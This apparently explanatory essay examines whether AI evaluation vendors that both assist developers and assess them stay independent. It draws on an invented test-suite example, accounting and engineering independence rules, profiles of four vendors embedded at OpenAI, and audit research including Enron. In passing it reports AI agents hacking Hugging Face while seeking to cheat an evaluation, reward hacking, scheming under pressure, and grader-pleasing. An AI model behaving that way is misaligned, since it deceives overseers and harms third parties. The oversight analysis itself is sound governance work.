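# Evaluation vendors that serve both AI developers and their evaluators: the effects on independence

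## What development, validation and audit are, and what independence means

An AI evaluation is a test or study of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well the company that built it (the developer) keeps it under control. A typical evaluation asks a model a few hundred or a few thousand questions and counts the answers that an expert would call wrong or dangerous. Developers run many evaluations themselves. They also buy them from evaluation vendors, which are outside commercial or non-profit organisations that supply tests, testing tools or finished assessments.

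Some vendors also sell training data, software or advice to the same developers, and some work for the governments that oversee developers. Accountants and software engineers know well the problem that arises when the person judging a piece of work has other reasons to care about the result.

### Why anyone wants an outside evaluation

A developer knows its own system better than an outside evaluator does. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, acknowledges that self-assessment benefits from access to the relevant material and that companies' internal methods were then more mature than external ones. Industry groups had also warned NTIA that companies would assess themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. NTIA still thought self-assessment unlikely to be enough, partly because people may judge their own work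 more leniently than an outsider would.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading developers, gives two reasons why self-testing is weak. A developer's staff may miss a risk because they share the assumptions that produced it. They may also have reasons not to look hard, since the company that decides whether a model is safe to release also wants to release it quickly. An outsider who works with several developers can also compare them, which no single developer can do. Much of the evidence is confidential or too technical for the people who need an answer, such as a hospital buying a chatbot or an insurer pricing its risks. An expert can examine the evidence in private and give them a conclusion they can use.

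A fresh perspective and freedom from conflicts of interest are separate benefits, though. A vendor with a new method may still need the developer's business, and one with no stake in the result may still test with the developer's flawed questions.

### Three functions

The usual terms for evaluations describe what the evaluator does. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming a specific claim, "evaluation" for measuring or analysing a system or the organisation running it, and "assessment" for work that may involve either or both. To judge independence, it helps more to ask who orders the work, who pays for it and who relies on the result.

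Development support is work that makes the system better, such as finding failures, supplying training data or advising on a fix. Validation is a check that the system works as intended, made for its developer or for a company about to deploy it. The current IEEE standard for checking systems, software and hardware similarly describes validation as a check that a product satisfies "its intended use and user needs" (IEEE, 2024). An audit examines a system or a company against stated criteria, and its conclusion is meant for people outside the company.

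| Function | Who orders it | Who pays | Who relies on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development support | The developer's engineers | The developer | The same engineers |
| Validation | Managers who decide on release or use | The developer or deployer | The same managers |
| Audit | A regulator, a customer, or the developer itself | Usually the developer | Regulators, customers, insurers, investors, the public |

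The last column matters most. An engineer who relies on a vendor's test can ask to see the raw answers, dispute the scoring or hire someone else next time. A hospital that relies on an audit usually did not choose the auditor and cannot see how it reached its conclusions. If the auditor is wrong, the hospital and its patients suffer much of the harm.

The labels on contracts and reports are a poor guide to whether work is development, validation or audit, and to whether it is independent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, uses "third-party assessment" for work that confirms a developer's own tests, work that tests a model by different methods, and work that adds expertise or staff the developer lacks. Supplying staff for a developer's own testing is very different from auditing the developer. "Third party" also has no settled meaning, even when applied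 to a firm that a developer hires to audit it. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) classifies such a firm, if ostensibly independent, as a third-party auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classifies it as a second party because it has a contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) classifies it as an "external" auditor and reserves "third party" for those the audited organisation did not hire.

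### One test suite, used three times

In this invented example, a developer called Osier is building a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A vendor called Tarnside owns a suite of 1,000 questions about doses and drug interactions, and counts an answer as a failure if it could hurt a patient.

In March, Osier's engineers buy the suite to improve the model. The chatbot fails 200 questions. Tarnside gives Osier the failed questions with notes on what went wrong, and designs a rule that makes the chatbot refer risky questions to a pharmacist. Osier trains the model on the failed questions, adds the rule and runs the suite again, and the chatbot fails 20. This is development support. Tarnside doesn't need to be independent for this work, because Osier wants to hear about every failure and pays Tarnside to find them.

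In June, Osier's release board has to decide whether the chatbot is ready. The board's limit is a failure rate of 3%. Tarnside runs the same suite and reports 2%, so the chatbot passes. But the engineers have spent three months fixing the model's answers to those questions, so the 2% is weaker evidence than it would have been in March, when the questions were new to the model. Suppose that 1,000 new questions of equal difficulty would have produced 90 failures. The rate that matters to patients would then be 9%, three times the limit. The board can still find this out by asking the engineers what they trained on and ordering new questions. Tarnside has some reason not to bring it up, since a poor result would reflect badly on its own advice.

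In September a regulator asks for a certificate from an outside body. Osier pays Tarnside to provide one, Tarnside runs the suite, the result is 2% again, and a hospital buys the chatbot on the strength of the certificate. The test is identical to June's, and every Tarnside employee may have been honest throughout. But the hospital has never heard of the work done in March and has no in-house engineers to ask about it. Fresh questions would fix the stale score, but Tarnside would still be certifying a safety rule that its own staff designed, for a customer that has already paid it twice.

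If Osier had tested its own model and published the 2% under its own name, the hospital would have known the source and could have trusted the figure less. A double role is harder to allow for, because readers trust the result as they would an outsider's. Being paid by the client does not in itself give an auditor a double role. A firm that audits Osier and does nothing else for anyone with a stake in the result has one role, although its fees raise a separate problem.

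### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors of company accounts have detailed rules for such situations. The *Handbook of International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025), from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), provides the most widely used vocabulary and distinguishes two kinds of independence. Independence of mind, or independence in fact, means being able to reach a conclusion free of influences that impair professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead "a reasonable and informed third party" to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

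This third party is hypothetical. IESBA says it need not be an accountant, but it has enough knowledge to understand the auditor's conclusions and weighs the relevant facts impartially. The test is therefore stricter than asking auditors whether they feel independent, but less strict than asking whether anyone at all might doubt their independence.

An evaluator can have either kind of independence without the other. Tarnside's lead tester may be willing to fail Osier's chatbot tomorrow without worrying about the next contract. The tester would then be independent in fact, but the hospital has no way to know it. Conversely, an evaluator with no ties to Osier may badly want the chatbot to fail, out of conviction or rivalry, and interpret every doubtful answer against it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification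 Organizations*, allow evaluators to hold values and views about AI, provided that these do not decide the finding in advance. They add that bias can shape what an expert notices and which evidence the expert pursues, even when the expert does not intend it.

I think this explains why so many independence rules deal with appearances.

Independence rules based on an evaluator's contracts, shareholdings and former employers can be checked by anyone with the right documents, whereas nobody can inspect a state of mind. Such rules will sometimes exclude people whose judgement was sound.

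### Five threats

IESBA sorts threats to an accountant's judgement into five kinds. These also apply to AI evaluation with little adaptation.

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest improperly influences the evaluator. A vendor that hopes to sell a developer next year's training data softens a finding that would delay the developer's launch.
- Self-review: the evaluator fails to judge properly some earlier work, its own or a colleague's, on which the present conclusion rests. A vendor that designed a chatbot's safety filter is later asked whether the filter works.
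- Advocacy: the evaluator promotes a client's position so far that objectivity suffers. A vendor that has told legislators a developer's model is safe then audits the model.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the evaluator too sympathetic to the client or too accepting of its work. An evaluator who has spent two years beside a developer's safety team accepts its explanation of an odd result without rerunning the test.
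- Intimidation: real or perceived pressure deters the evaluator from acting objectively. A developer hints that a vendor will lose access to unreleased models if it publishes a harsh report.

One circumstance can create several threats at once. By September, Tarnside faces both self-interest and self-review threats, and perhaps a familiarity threat too. The self-review threat extends to its tools. IESBA's examples of this threat for accountants employed inside companies include technology that draws on the accountant's or employer's own expertise or judgement, which describes an in-house test suite fairly well.

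Under the code, an accountant who identifies a threat must decide whether a reasonable third party would consider it to be at an acceptable level. If not, the accountant must remove its cause, apply safeguards that reduce it, or decline the work. Tarnside could forgo further advisory contracts, which would remove much of the self-interest, but it cannot undo the advice it gave in March. It could assign the audit to staff who had no part in that advice. If a reasonable third party would still doubt the result, Tarnside should decline the audit.

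### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Software engineers divide independence differently. When a programming error could kill someone or lose a spacecraft, a separate team often checks the software. This is called independent verification and validation. An annex to the 2004 edition of IEEE standard 1012 defines the team's independence by three parameters (IEEE, 2005).

Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in development and who form their own understanding of the problem. They should also use or build their own tools, because an error in a shared tool can hide an error in the software. IEEE allows some sharing, for instance of simulations too expensive to build twice, but the checkers must first test the shared tool for such errors, unless it is an off-the-shelf product with a long history of use.

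Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the checking and chooses what to examine, the methods and the schedule. It reports to the developers and to the managers of the whole programme at the same time, without needing anyone's approval. Financial independence means that the development organisation does not control the checkers' budget, so it cannot block an unwelcome test by withholding money.

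IEEE then grades five common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate team that reports to the main contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
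| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who check that colleagues follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

Regulations and standards generally require the classical form where an error could kill people, but IEEE also considers the weaker forms legitimate. Integrated checkers see work in progress and can report a fault before the developers build on it, and internal checkers already know the system. In both cases, the programme trades some independence for speed or knowledge, and the main argument for letting AI vendors combine services rests on the same trade.

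In AI, the word "embedded" has nearly the opposite meaning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses it for independent evaluators who receive employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. If such evaluators control their own budget and programme of work, they are closest to IEEE's integrated form.

A vendor can have one kind of independence and lack another. Suppose the regulator holds Tarnside's audit fee in advance and lets it plan the tests as it likes. Tarnside has financial and managerial independence, but it lost its technical independence in March, when its staff helped to shape the chatbot. A rival with fresh staff and new questions would be technically independent, but would lack managerial independence if its contract let Osier choose the tests and approve the report. The accountants' code also fills a gap in the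 engineers' scheme, since IEEE's financial parameter concerns control of the budget for the check. A vendor could satisfy that parameter and still hope to sell Osier something else next year.

An AI evaluator needs access to the model it tests, and often a great deal of computing power. Neither scheme treats dependence on the suppliers of these resources as a separate category. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) asks that evaluators be free from undue influence by these suppliers as well as by the developer. It also requires that evaluators be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep doing so over time. The paper separates authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure. A vendor may write every question, set the pass mark and publish whatever it finds, but still be unable to repeat the test if the developer cuts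 off its access.

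## AI evaluation firms that hold more than one role

Real evaluation vendors combine roles less neatly than Tarnside, the invented vendor that sold one developer advice, then a test, then a certificate. As of late 2026, Goodfire sells software for finding and repairing faults in AI models, and Apollo Research sells a monitoring product while also assessing whether a developer's safeguards would catch a misbehaving model. Transluce chairs a body that writes standards for evaluators.

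All three, and a fourth vendor, METR, have agreements to work inside OpenAI. OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Other vendors also have more than one role. Scale AI and Faculty have worked for both AI companies and governments, and the research group Epoch AI built its FrontierMath test with OpenAI's money. But the four vendors at OpenAI make a good comparison because they have the same title, "embedded assessor", for quite different jobs.

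### How evaluators came to work inside developers

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only when it was nearly ready for release. OpenAI says in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of unreleased models since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of long unsupervised work, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, and it says such testers apply their own methods.

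Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external testers need access to more than the finished model. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst harm could happen in that period. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. A tester who receives only the finished model can't examine the internal use or the procedures.

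In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, working without human direction, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the agents were looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Apollo argues that tests of a final model could not have caught this behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development.

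Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Anthropic reported in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff had such access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

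OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx thought these conversations were important because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

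The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily invited credible outsiders, but judged that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. Both points seem fair. The announcement describes access that includes unreleased models, source code and training data, far more than a tester of finished models usually sees, but OpenAI decides what each assessor needs.

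### Goodfire

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its commercial product, Silico, is a platform with versions for language models, life sciences and robotics. The company also publishes research. In the September 2026 study that discusses the Hugging Face attack, Goodfire reported that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score by cheating at its task. Its researchers built probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, to pick up this signal while the model runs.

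The same skills are useful for fixing models, which is a form of development support. In September the research institute Ai2 described how Goodfire had used Ai2's open training tools to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested targeted fixes and kept the model's broader gains in ability.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks much the same. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes from the announcement, OpenAI says the main objective is "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". Goodfire's researchers will work inside the company and use the Goodfire platform. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

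The people who rely on the result are mostly the engineers and researchers who build the model, so by the earlier test the work is development support, whatever title OpenAI gives it. Mowshowitz similarly writes that it "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". OpenAI's description of the audience and purpose supports him on the nature of the work. His suggestion of an ordinary commercial contract goes further than that description, because OpenAI doesn't mention a fee in it.

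There is nothing improper about a developer hiring people to debug its models, and more interpretability work may well make them safer. But a legislator who hears that four independent organisations, including Goodfire, are assessing OpenAI could reasonably suppose that all four will report to the public on whether its models are safe. Goodfire's assignment is to find faults during training so that OpenAI can fix them, and it can succeed even if no outsider ever learns of those faults.

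Goodfire is also "Anthropic-backed", according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, so one of its shareholders competes directly with OpenAI, where Goodfire's researchers are now working. It isn't obvious how this would influence them. Anthropic gains as an investor if Goodfire wins business from OpenAI, which gives Goodfire a reason to please OpenAI, but Anthropic might also gain as a rival from bad news about OpenAI's models. Both pressures would be slight if Anthropic's stake is small.

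The Information reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. A companion piece, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, said the talks concerned a possible acquisition or partnership. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire.

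A partnership of some sort followed. The embedded role may have grown out of the same commercial talks, though this is inferred from the order of events. During such talks, a vendor has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Publishing a harsh finding could jeopardize a sale worth billions of dollars, which is far more than the year's fees an evaluator might otherwise be willing to risk. Turning down an offer removes only part of this pressure, because the buyer can come back.

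Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it stayed independent. "More valuable" could mean more useful to the world, worth more money, or both. This doesn't show that Goodfire wanted to protect its judgement as an evaluator, although staying independent does help with that.

These claims rest on evidence of quite different strength:

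| Claim about Goodfire | Basis |
|---|---|
| It sells a platform, Silico, to outside customers | Goodfire's own website |
| It helps OpenAI monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it |
| Anthropic has invested in it | A description by The Information |
| OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion | A report by The Information |
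| It refused because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise | A report that Mowshowitz relays |
| Its work for OpenAI is contract work | Mowshowitz's inference |
| The embedded role grew out of the takeover talks | Inference from the order of events |

None of this shows that Goodfire has softened a finding. The conflict would become serious if someone later asked Goodfire to certify a model it had helped debug, because it would then be reviewing its own work, as Tarnside was in September. Its probes could also become less informative over time, as Tarnside's questions did. If engineers repeatedly adjusted training until a probe stopped flagging cheating, the absence of a flag would be weaker evidence that the model had stopped cheating.

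### Apollo Research

Apollo Research is best known for studying scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people who developed it or use it. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a December 2024 evaluation in which Apollo tested six leading models and found several capable of scheming when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. Apollo also contributes to system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it looked for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with pre-release versions.

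Apollo Research is also a research partner of OpenAI and offers a monitoring product, Watcher. Both roles bear on its independence. Apollo's announcement of its work inside OpenAI, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), has an invitation to try Watcher at the top of the page.

The pilot gives six Apollo staff four months at OpenAI to assess four claims in two stages:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert action against their developers' intentions.
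- Strong tests fail to draw such behaviour out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first stage, OpenAI agreed to supply selected models and checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), training data, records of changes to the training, and access to monitoring systems. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

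This is much closer to an audit than Goodfire's assignment, because there are stated claims to test and people outside the company will read the conclusions. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight on the grounds that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate the most advanced models, and has pointed to outside organisations like Apollo instead. Legislators who accept that argument are relying on Apollo's judgement.

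One of Apollo's other roles that could threaten that judgement is offering Watcher, a monitoring product. The fourth claim concerns detection, and a report that OpenAI could miss subversion would make monitoring products in general look more necessary, so Apollo has a small commercial reason to be harsh. If OpenAI were a Watcher customer, Apollo would have a reason to be lenient, and might even be assessing its own product. A list of the developers that use Watcher would show which of these applies.

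The joint research creates a milder form of self-review. Apollo and OpenAI stress-tested training methods meant to prevent scheming, and Apollo must now judge whether training encouraged subversion. If OpenAI used those methods on the model Apollo is assessing, Apollo would be revisiting a subject on which the two have already published conclusions. But stress-testing a method is very different from designing one. Some of the joint results were also unflattering to OpenAI, because they showed that as reward-based training continued, models could increasingly favour their grader's preferences over users' instructions.

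Apollo has shown little sign of fearing its client since the announcement. Less than three weeks later, its head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and that the company was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo, judging the access on offer too limited for Apollo to assess the claims it had set out to.

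*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo went ahead anyway, presumably because partial access seemed better than none. It had spent the autumn arguing that embedded evaluation was necessary and taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, so it had some stake in the pilot going well. Its early complaint gives readers a reason to be cautious about any reassuring conclusion if the pilot's scope stays narrow.

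### Transluce

Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory that publishes evaluations and investigations of AI incidents. It lists one product, Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot in unusual detail.

For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking to assess how well the tests capture the models' actual behavior. The staff can read the models' raw chains of thought (the working notes a model writes before it answers) and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. They can also use some of their own tools, which gives them some of the technical independence set out in the engineers' standard.

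Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing power and provides devices and a temporary workspace. The lack of payment removes the most obvious self-interest threat. Others remain, because an unpaid evaluator can still have an interest in being invited back. The two organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, and Transluce expects it to lead to a larger programme of placing evaluators inside developers.

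OpenAI also approves the individual staff members, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and will list the requests that OpenAI refused.

Transluce staff can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they are not allowed to publish results about such models. If the internal model cheated on tests far more often than any released one, a complete account would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can take the matter up with the company, but the public would read only about released models. The pilot therefore gives OpenAI's overseers a confidential check on internal models, while for released models it is closer to a public audit. Transluce says its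 access isn't comparable to the "employee-like" kind.

Transluce's second role is setting standards. It founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. Transluce's *Governance* page lists two of the forum's publications. AEF-1, from December 2025, is a standard and checklist for independent evaluations, and Transluce will report its own working conditions against it. An open letter from September 2026, signed by more than 200 people, called on all leading developers to embed independent evaluators, which is the kind of work Transluce now does.

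Somebody with experience of evaluation has to write such a standard, and few people have much experience of working inside a developer. Transluce also plans to use the checklist to disclose its conditions, so readers can see where those conditions fell short. The arrangement would be more worrying if the forum began to certify evaluators, because its chair would then have a say in who could compete with Transluce.

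### METR

METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and how much risk they pose. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. OpenAI has used METR's time-horizon tests as part of its outside testing before releasing models.

METR has also tried assessing whole companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each participant, then wrote the public version after the participants approved which non-public information it could disclose. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than tied to product launches, so a developer can't avoid scrutiny just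 by keeping a model in-house.

Under this procedure, an evaluator can reach its own conclusions but still depend on the companies it evaluates for the evidence it shows readers. If a company withholds an embarrassing figure, METR's opinion stays the same, but readers may find it harder to check.

METR has roles in both embedded programmes. After working at Anthropic, it published a report in November on how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. NPR credits the report with raising concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build its own successors without human help. At least one embedded arrangement has therefore produced a worrying public finding, although a finding about speed may harm a developer less than a finding that its safeguards failed.

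METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. The first looks for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a long stretch of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, and searches for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The second assessment, for which there is only a preliminary agreement, would examine OpenAI's monitors, which METR had recently stress-tested.

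METR's second assessment of OpenAI's monitors raises a smaller version of Tarnside's problem. If OpenAI fixed the weaknesses METR found the first time, METR would partly be judging repairs that followed its own findings. It can reduce this problem by inventing new attacks or assigning new people. But evaluators who already know a monitoring system will probably find its weaknesses faster, so repeat assessments also have a benefit.

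Because METR works inside two rival companies, it can compare them and depends less on the goodwill of either. But both companies know that METR wants to continue this work, and it holds confidential information from each.

### When a developer buys an evaluation firm

OpenAI bought Promptfoo in 2026, acquiring its open-source tool that businesses use to test AI applications and look for ways to break them. Goodfire reportedly turned down a sale to OpenAI.

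When an AI developer buys the maker of an evaluation tool, customers who use the tool to compare that developer's models with competitors' are relying on a tool that one of the suppliers owns. Suppose a bank runs the same 500 prompts through an OpenAI model and a competitor's, and picks the one that fails less often. The toolmaker had no direct stake in the result before OpenAI bought it. Even without tampering with scores, OpenAI could now affect the result by putting less work into keeping the tool working well with rival models, or by adding attacks that its own models already resist.

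Open-source code limits the damage, because the bank can read the scoring rules and keep an old copy. But the bank would find it harder to replace the people who updated the tool as models changed. Customers may also have stored test results with the vendor, and those results could reveal where a rival's model is weak. The contracts determine whether a new owner may look at them.

The prospect of being bought by an AI developer can affect an evaluation firm's judgement before any deal is signed. A start-up's founders and investors usually hope to sell their shares one day, and AI developers are among the most likely buyers of a firm that tests AI models. Non-profits such as METR and Transluce have no shareholders who could profit from a sale, though a developer can still hire their staff.

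In the table below, a question mark stands for a point that the works discussed in this section leave open.

| Firm | Helps developers improve models or safeguards | Reports to the public on developers | Product | Paid by OpenAI for embedded work | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Yes, its main job at OpenAI | Some findings, as a secondary aim | Silico | ? | Anthropic is an investor; OpenAI explored buying it |
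| Apollo Research | Joint research with OpenAI on preventing scheming | Yes, two reports planned | Watcher | ? | Argued publicly for embedded evaluation |
| Transluce | Gives OpenAI feedback on its internal tests | Yes, but only on released models in this pilot | Docent | No, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum |
| METR | Stress-tests OpenAI's monitors | Yes | ? | ? | Also works inside Anthropic |
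| Promptfoo | Yes, through its testing tool | ? | Open-source testing tool | Not an embedded assessor | OpenAI owns it |

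## Selling other services to the audited client: the evidence from accounting

Evaluators have worked inside AI developers for only a few months, which is too little time to show whether a vendor judges a developer more gently when it also sells that developer software or advice. For decades, many accounting firms have checked a company's accounts on behalf of its investors while also selling that company tax advice, computer systems or consulting. Researchers have compared tens of thousands of audits to find out whether these non-audit services do harm, but the harm is hard to find, even though the best-known scandal looks damning.

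### Two opposed effects

Habib (2012), in *Non-Audit Service Fees and Financial Reporting Quality*, traces the usual argument against combining services to a 1981 model by the accounting researcher DeAngelo. An auditor who already knows a client can do next year's audit more cheaply than a new auditor could, and switching would be costly for the client. The auditor can therefore expect to earn more from the client than the work costs. The auditor loses this excess, which DeAngelo called a quasi-rent, if an unwelcome opinion drives the client away.

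Suppose an audit brings in $1 million a year and costs the auditor $900,000 to perform. Losing the client would cost the auditor $100,000 a year in profit. If the auditor also sells the client $1 million of consulting a year that costs $700,000 to provide, the loss rises to $400,000. The consulting doubles total fees but quadruples the profit at stake, because it has a higher margin than the audit.

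Consulting can also create a self-review threat, for instance if the auditor has to audit an accounting system it designed for the client. That threat would exist even if the auditor earned nothing from the consulting.

Knowledge spillover works in the other direction. Consultants who install a company's sales system learn how it records a sale and where errors are likely, and they can tell the audit team. The auditor then finds more errors, or the same errors in fewer hours. Researchers usually cite Simunic's *Auditing, Consulting, and Auditor Independence* (1984) for this effect. In a passage that Habib quotes, Simunic also points out that auditors can keep part of the savings as profit, which gives them another reason to hold on to the client. If spillover cut the cost of the invented audit by $100,000 and the fee stayed the same, losing the client would cost the auditor $500,000. Strong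 competition between auditors would push the fee down and remove this extra incentive.

DeAngelo's definition of audit quality has two parts, finding a serious error and reporting it. Selling extra services can make the first more likely and the second less likely. Suppose an auditor finds 60% of serious errors and reports 90% of those, so investors hear about 54%. If consulting work raises the first figure to 80% but the fear of losing the client lowers the second to 60%, investors hear about only 48%, even though the auditor finds more errors. Most studies can measure only the net effect.

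### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron was the seventh largest publicly traded company in the United States when it declared bankruptcy in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five biggest accounting firms. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, of which about $25 million was for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Consulting fees had first exceeded audit fees the year before.

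Enron's directors found the arrangement, which the company called "an integrated audit", reassuring. Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor who chaired the board's audit committee for more than ten years, made the knowledge-spillover argument. He maintained that Enron benefited from having Andersen involved day to day and helping to design its most complex transactions from the start.

Those transactions included the Raptors, a set of entities that Enron used to hedge against losses, although the hedges ultimately depended on Enron's own stock. Andersen charged about $1.3 million for work on them and gave advice at every step. In 2001 it decided that the accounting method it had advocated for the Raptors broke accounting rules. The correction reduced shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion, and several directors told the subcommittee that this was when they first realised Enron was in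 trouble.

Andersen's staff had repeatedly raised concerns about the Raptors, but Enron's directors said that nobody at the firm had passed these on to them. At a meeting in February 2001, Andersen discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's finance chief, estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided that it could manage the risks, according to documents described by Fox News (2015). The following month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed a senior partner, Carl Bass, from his role overseeing the Enron work. By DeAngelo's definition, the audit seems to have failed mainly in reporting problems rather than in discovering them.

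Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke at a hearing whether any auditor had ever come to him and admitted being too close to management. Jaedicke said no and added that auditors "would not last very long if they did that".

The subcommittee recommended that companies stop buying consulting from their auditors. Enron is good evidence that a combined service can go wrong as critics had feared, but it can't show how much the consulting mattered. The $25 million audit fee would have given the auditor a strong reason to keep Enron happy even without the other $27 million. The Senate also doesn't hold hearings about combined services that work well, so researchers needed figures for ordinary companies to find out how often such services do harm.

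### The first large studies

In 2001, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to require public companies to disclose what they paid their auditors. *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used the first batch of disclosures. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices* describes the sample as 3,074 non-financial companies. More than 95% of them bought other services from their auditor, and these services made up about half of what the average company paid the auditor. The SEC had based its rules on data suggesting that only a little over a quarter of audit clients bought such services.

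The researchers could not observe whether an auditor had given way to a client, so they looked for signs in the accounts. One sign was a profit that exactly met analysts' forecasts or beat them by a cent per share, because the company may have adjusted its figures to get there. Companies with high non-audit fees reported such profits more often and fell just short less often. A typical company's chance of meeting or just beating the forecast rose by 8% with a move from the quarter of companies with the lowest share of non-audit fees to the quarter with the highest.

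Companies that bought more non-audit services also had larger discretionary accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash its operations brought in, and the discretionary part is whatever a statistical model of the industry can't predict. Large discretionary accruals can mean that managers are recording sales early or holding back profits to report in a bad year. A further test looked for suspiciously small increases in profit over the previous year and found no such relationship.

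Karen Nelson, one of the three researchers, stressed that adjusting profits within the rules is different from fraud, and that the results did not rule out benefits from knowledge transfer. Companies also choose how much consulting to buy. A company going through a merger may need a lot of advice and have unusual accruals, even if its auditor is strict.

Other researchers soon challenged the result. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) ran similar tests on 3,069 observations, each covering one company in one year, and adjusted the accruals for the company's performance. They also objected to using the share of fees from other services to measure an auditor's incentive to please a client. A company that pays $50,000 for auditing and $50,000 for advice has the same share as one that pays $25 million for each, though the auditor would lose far more revenue if the second client left.

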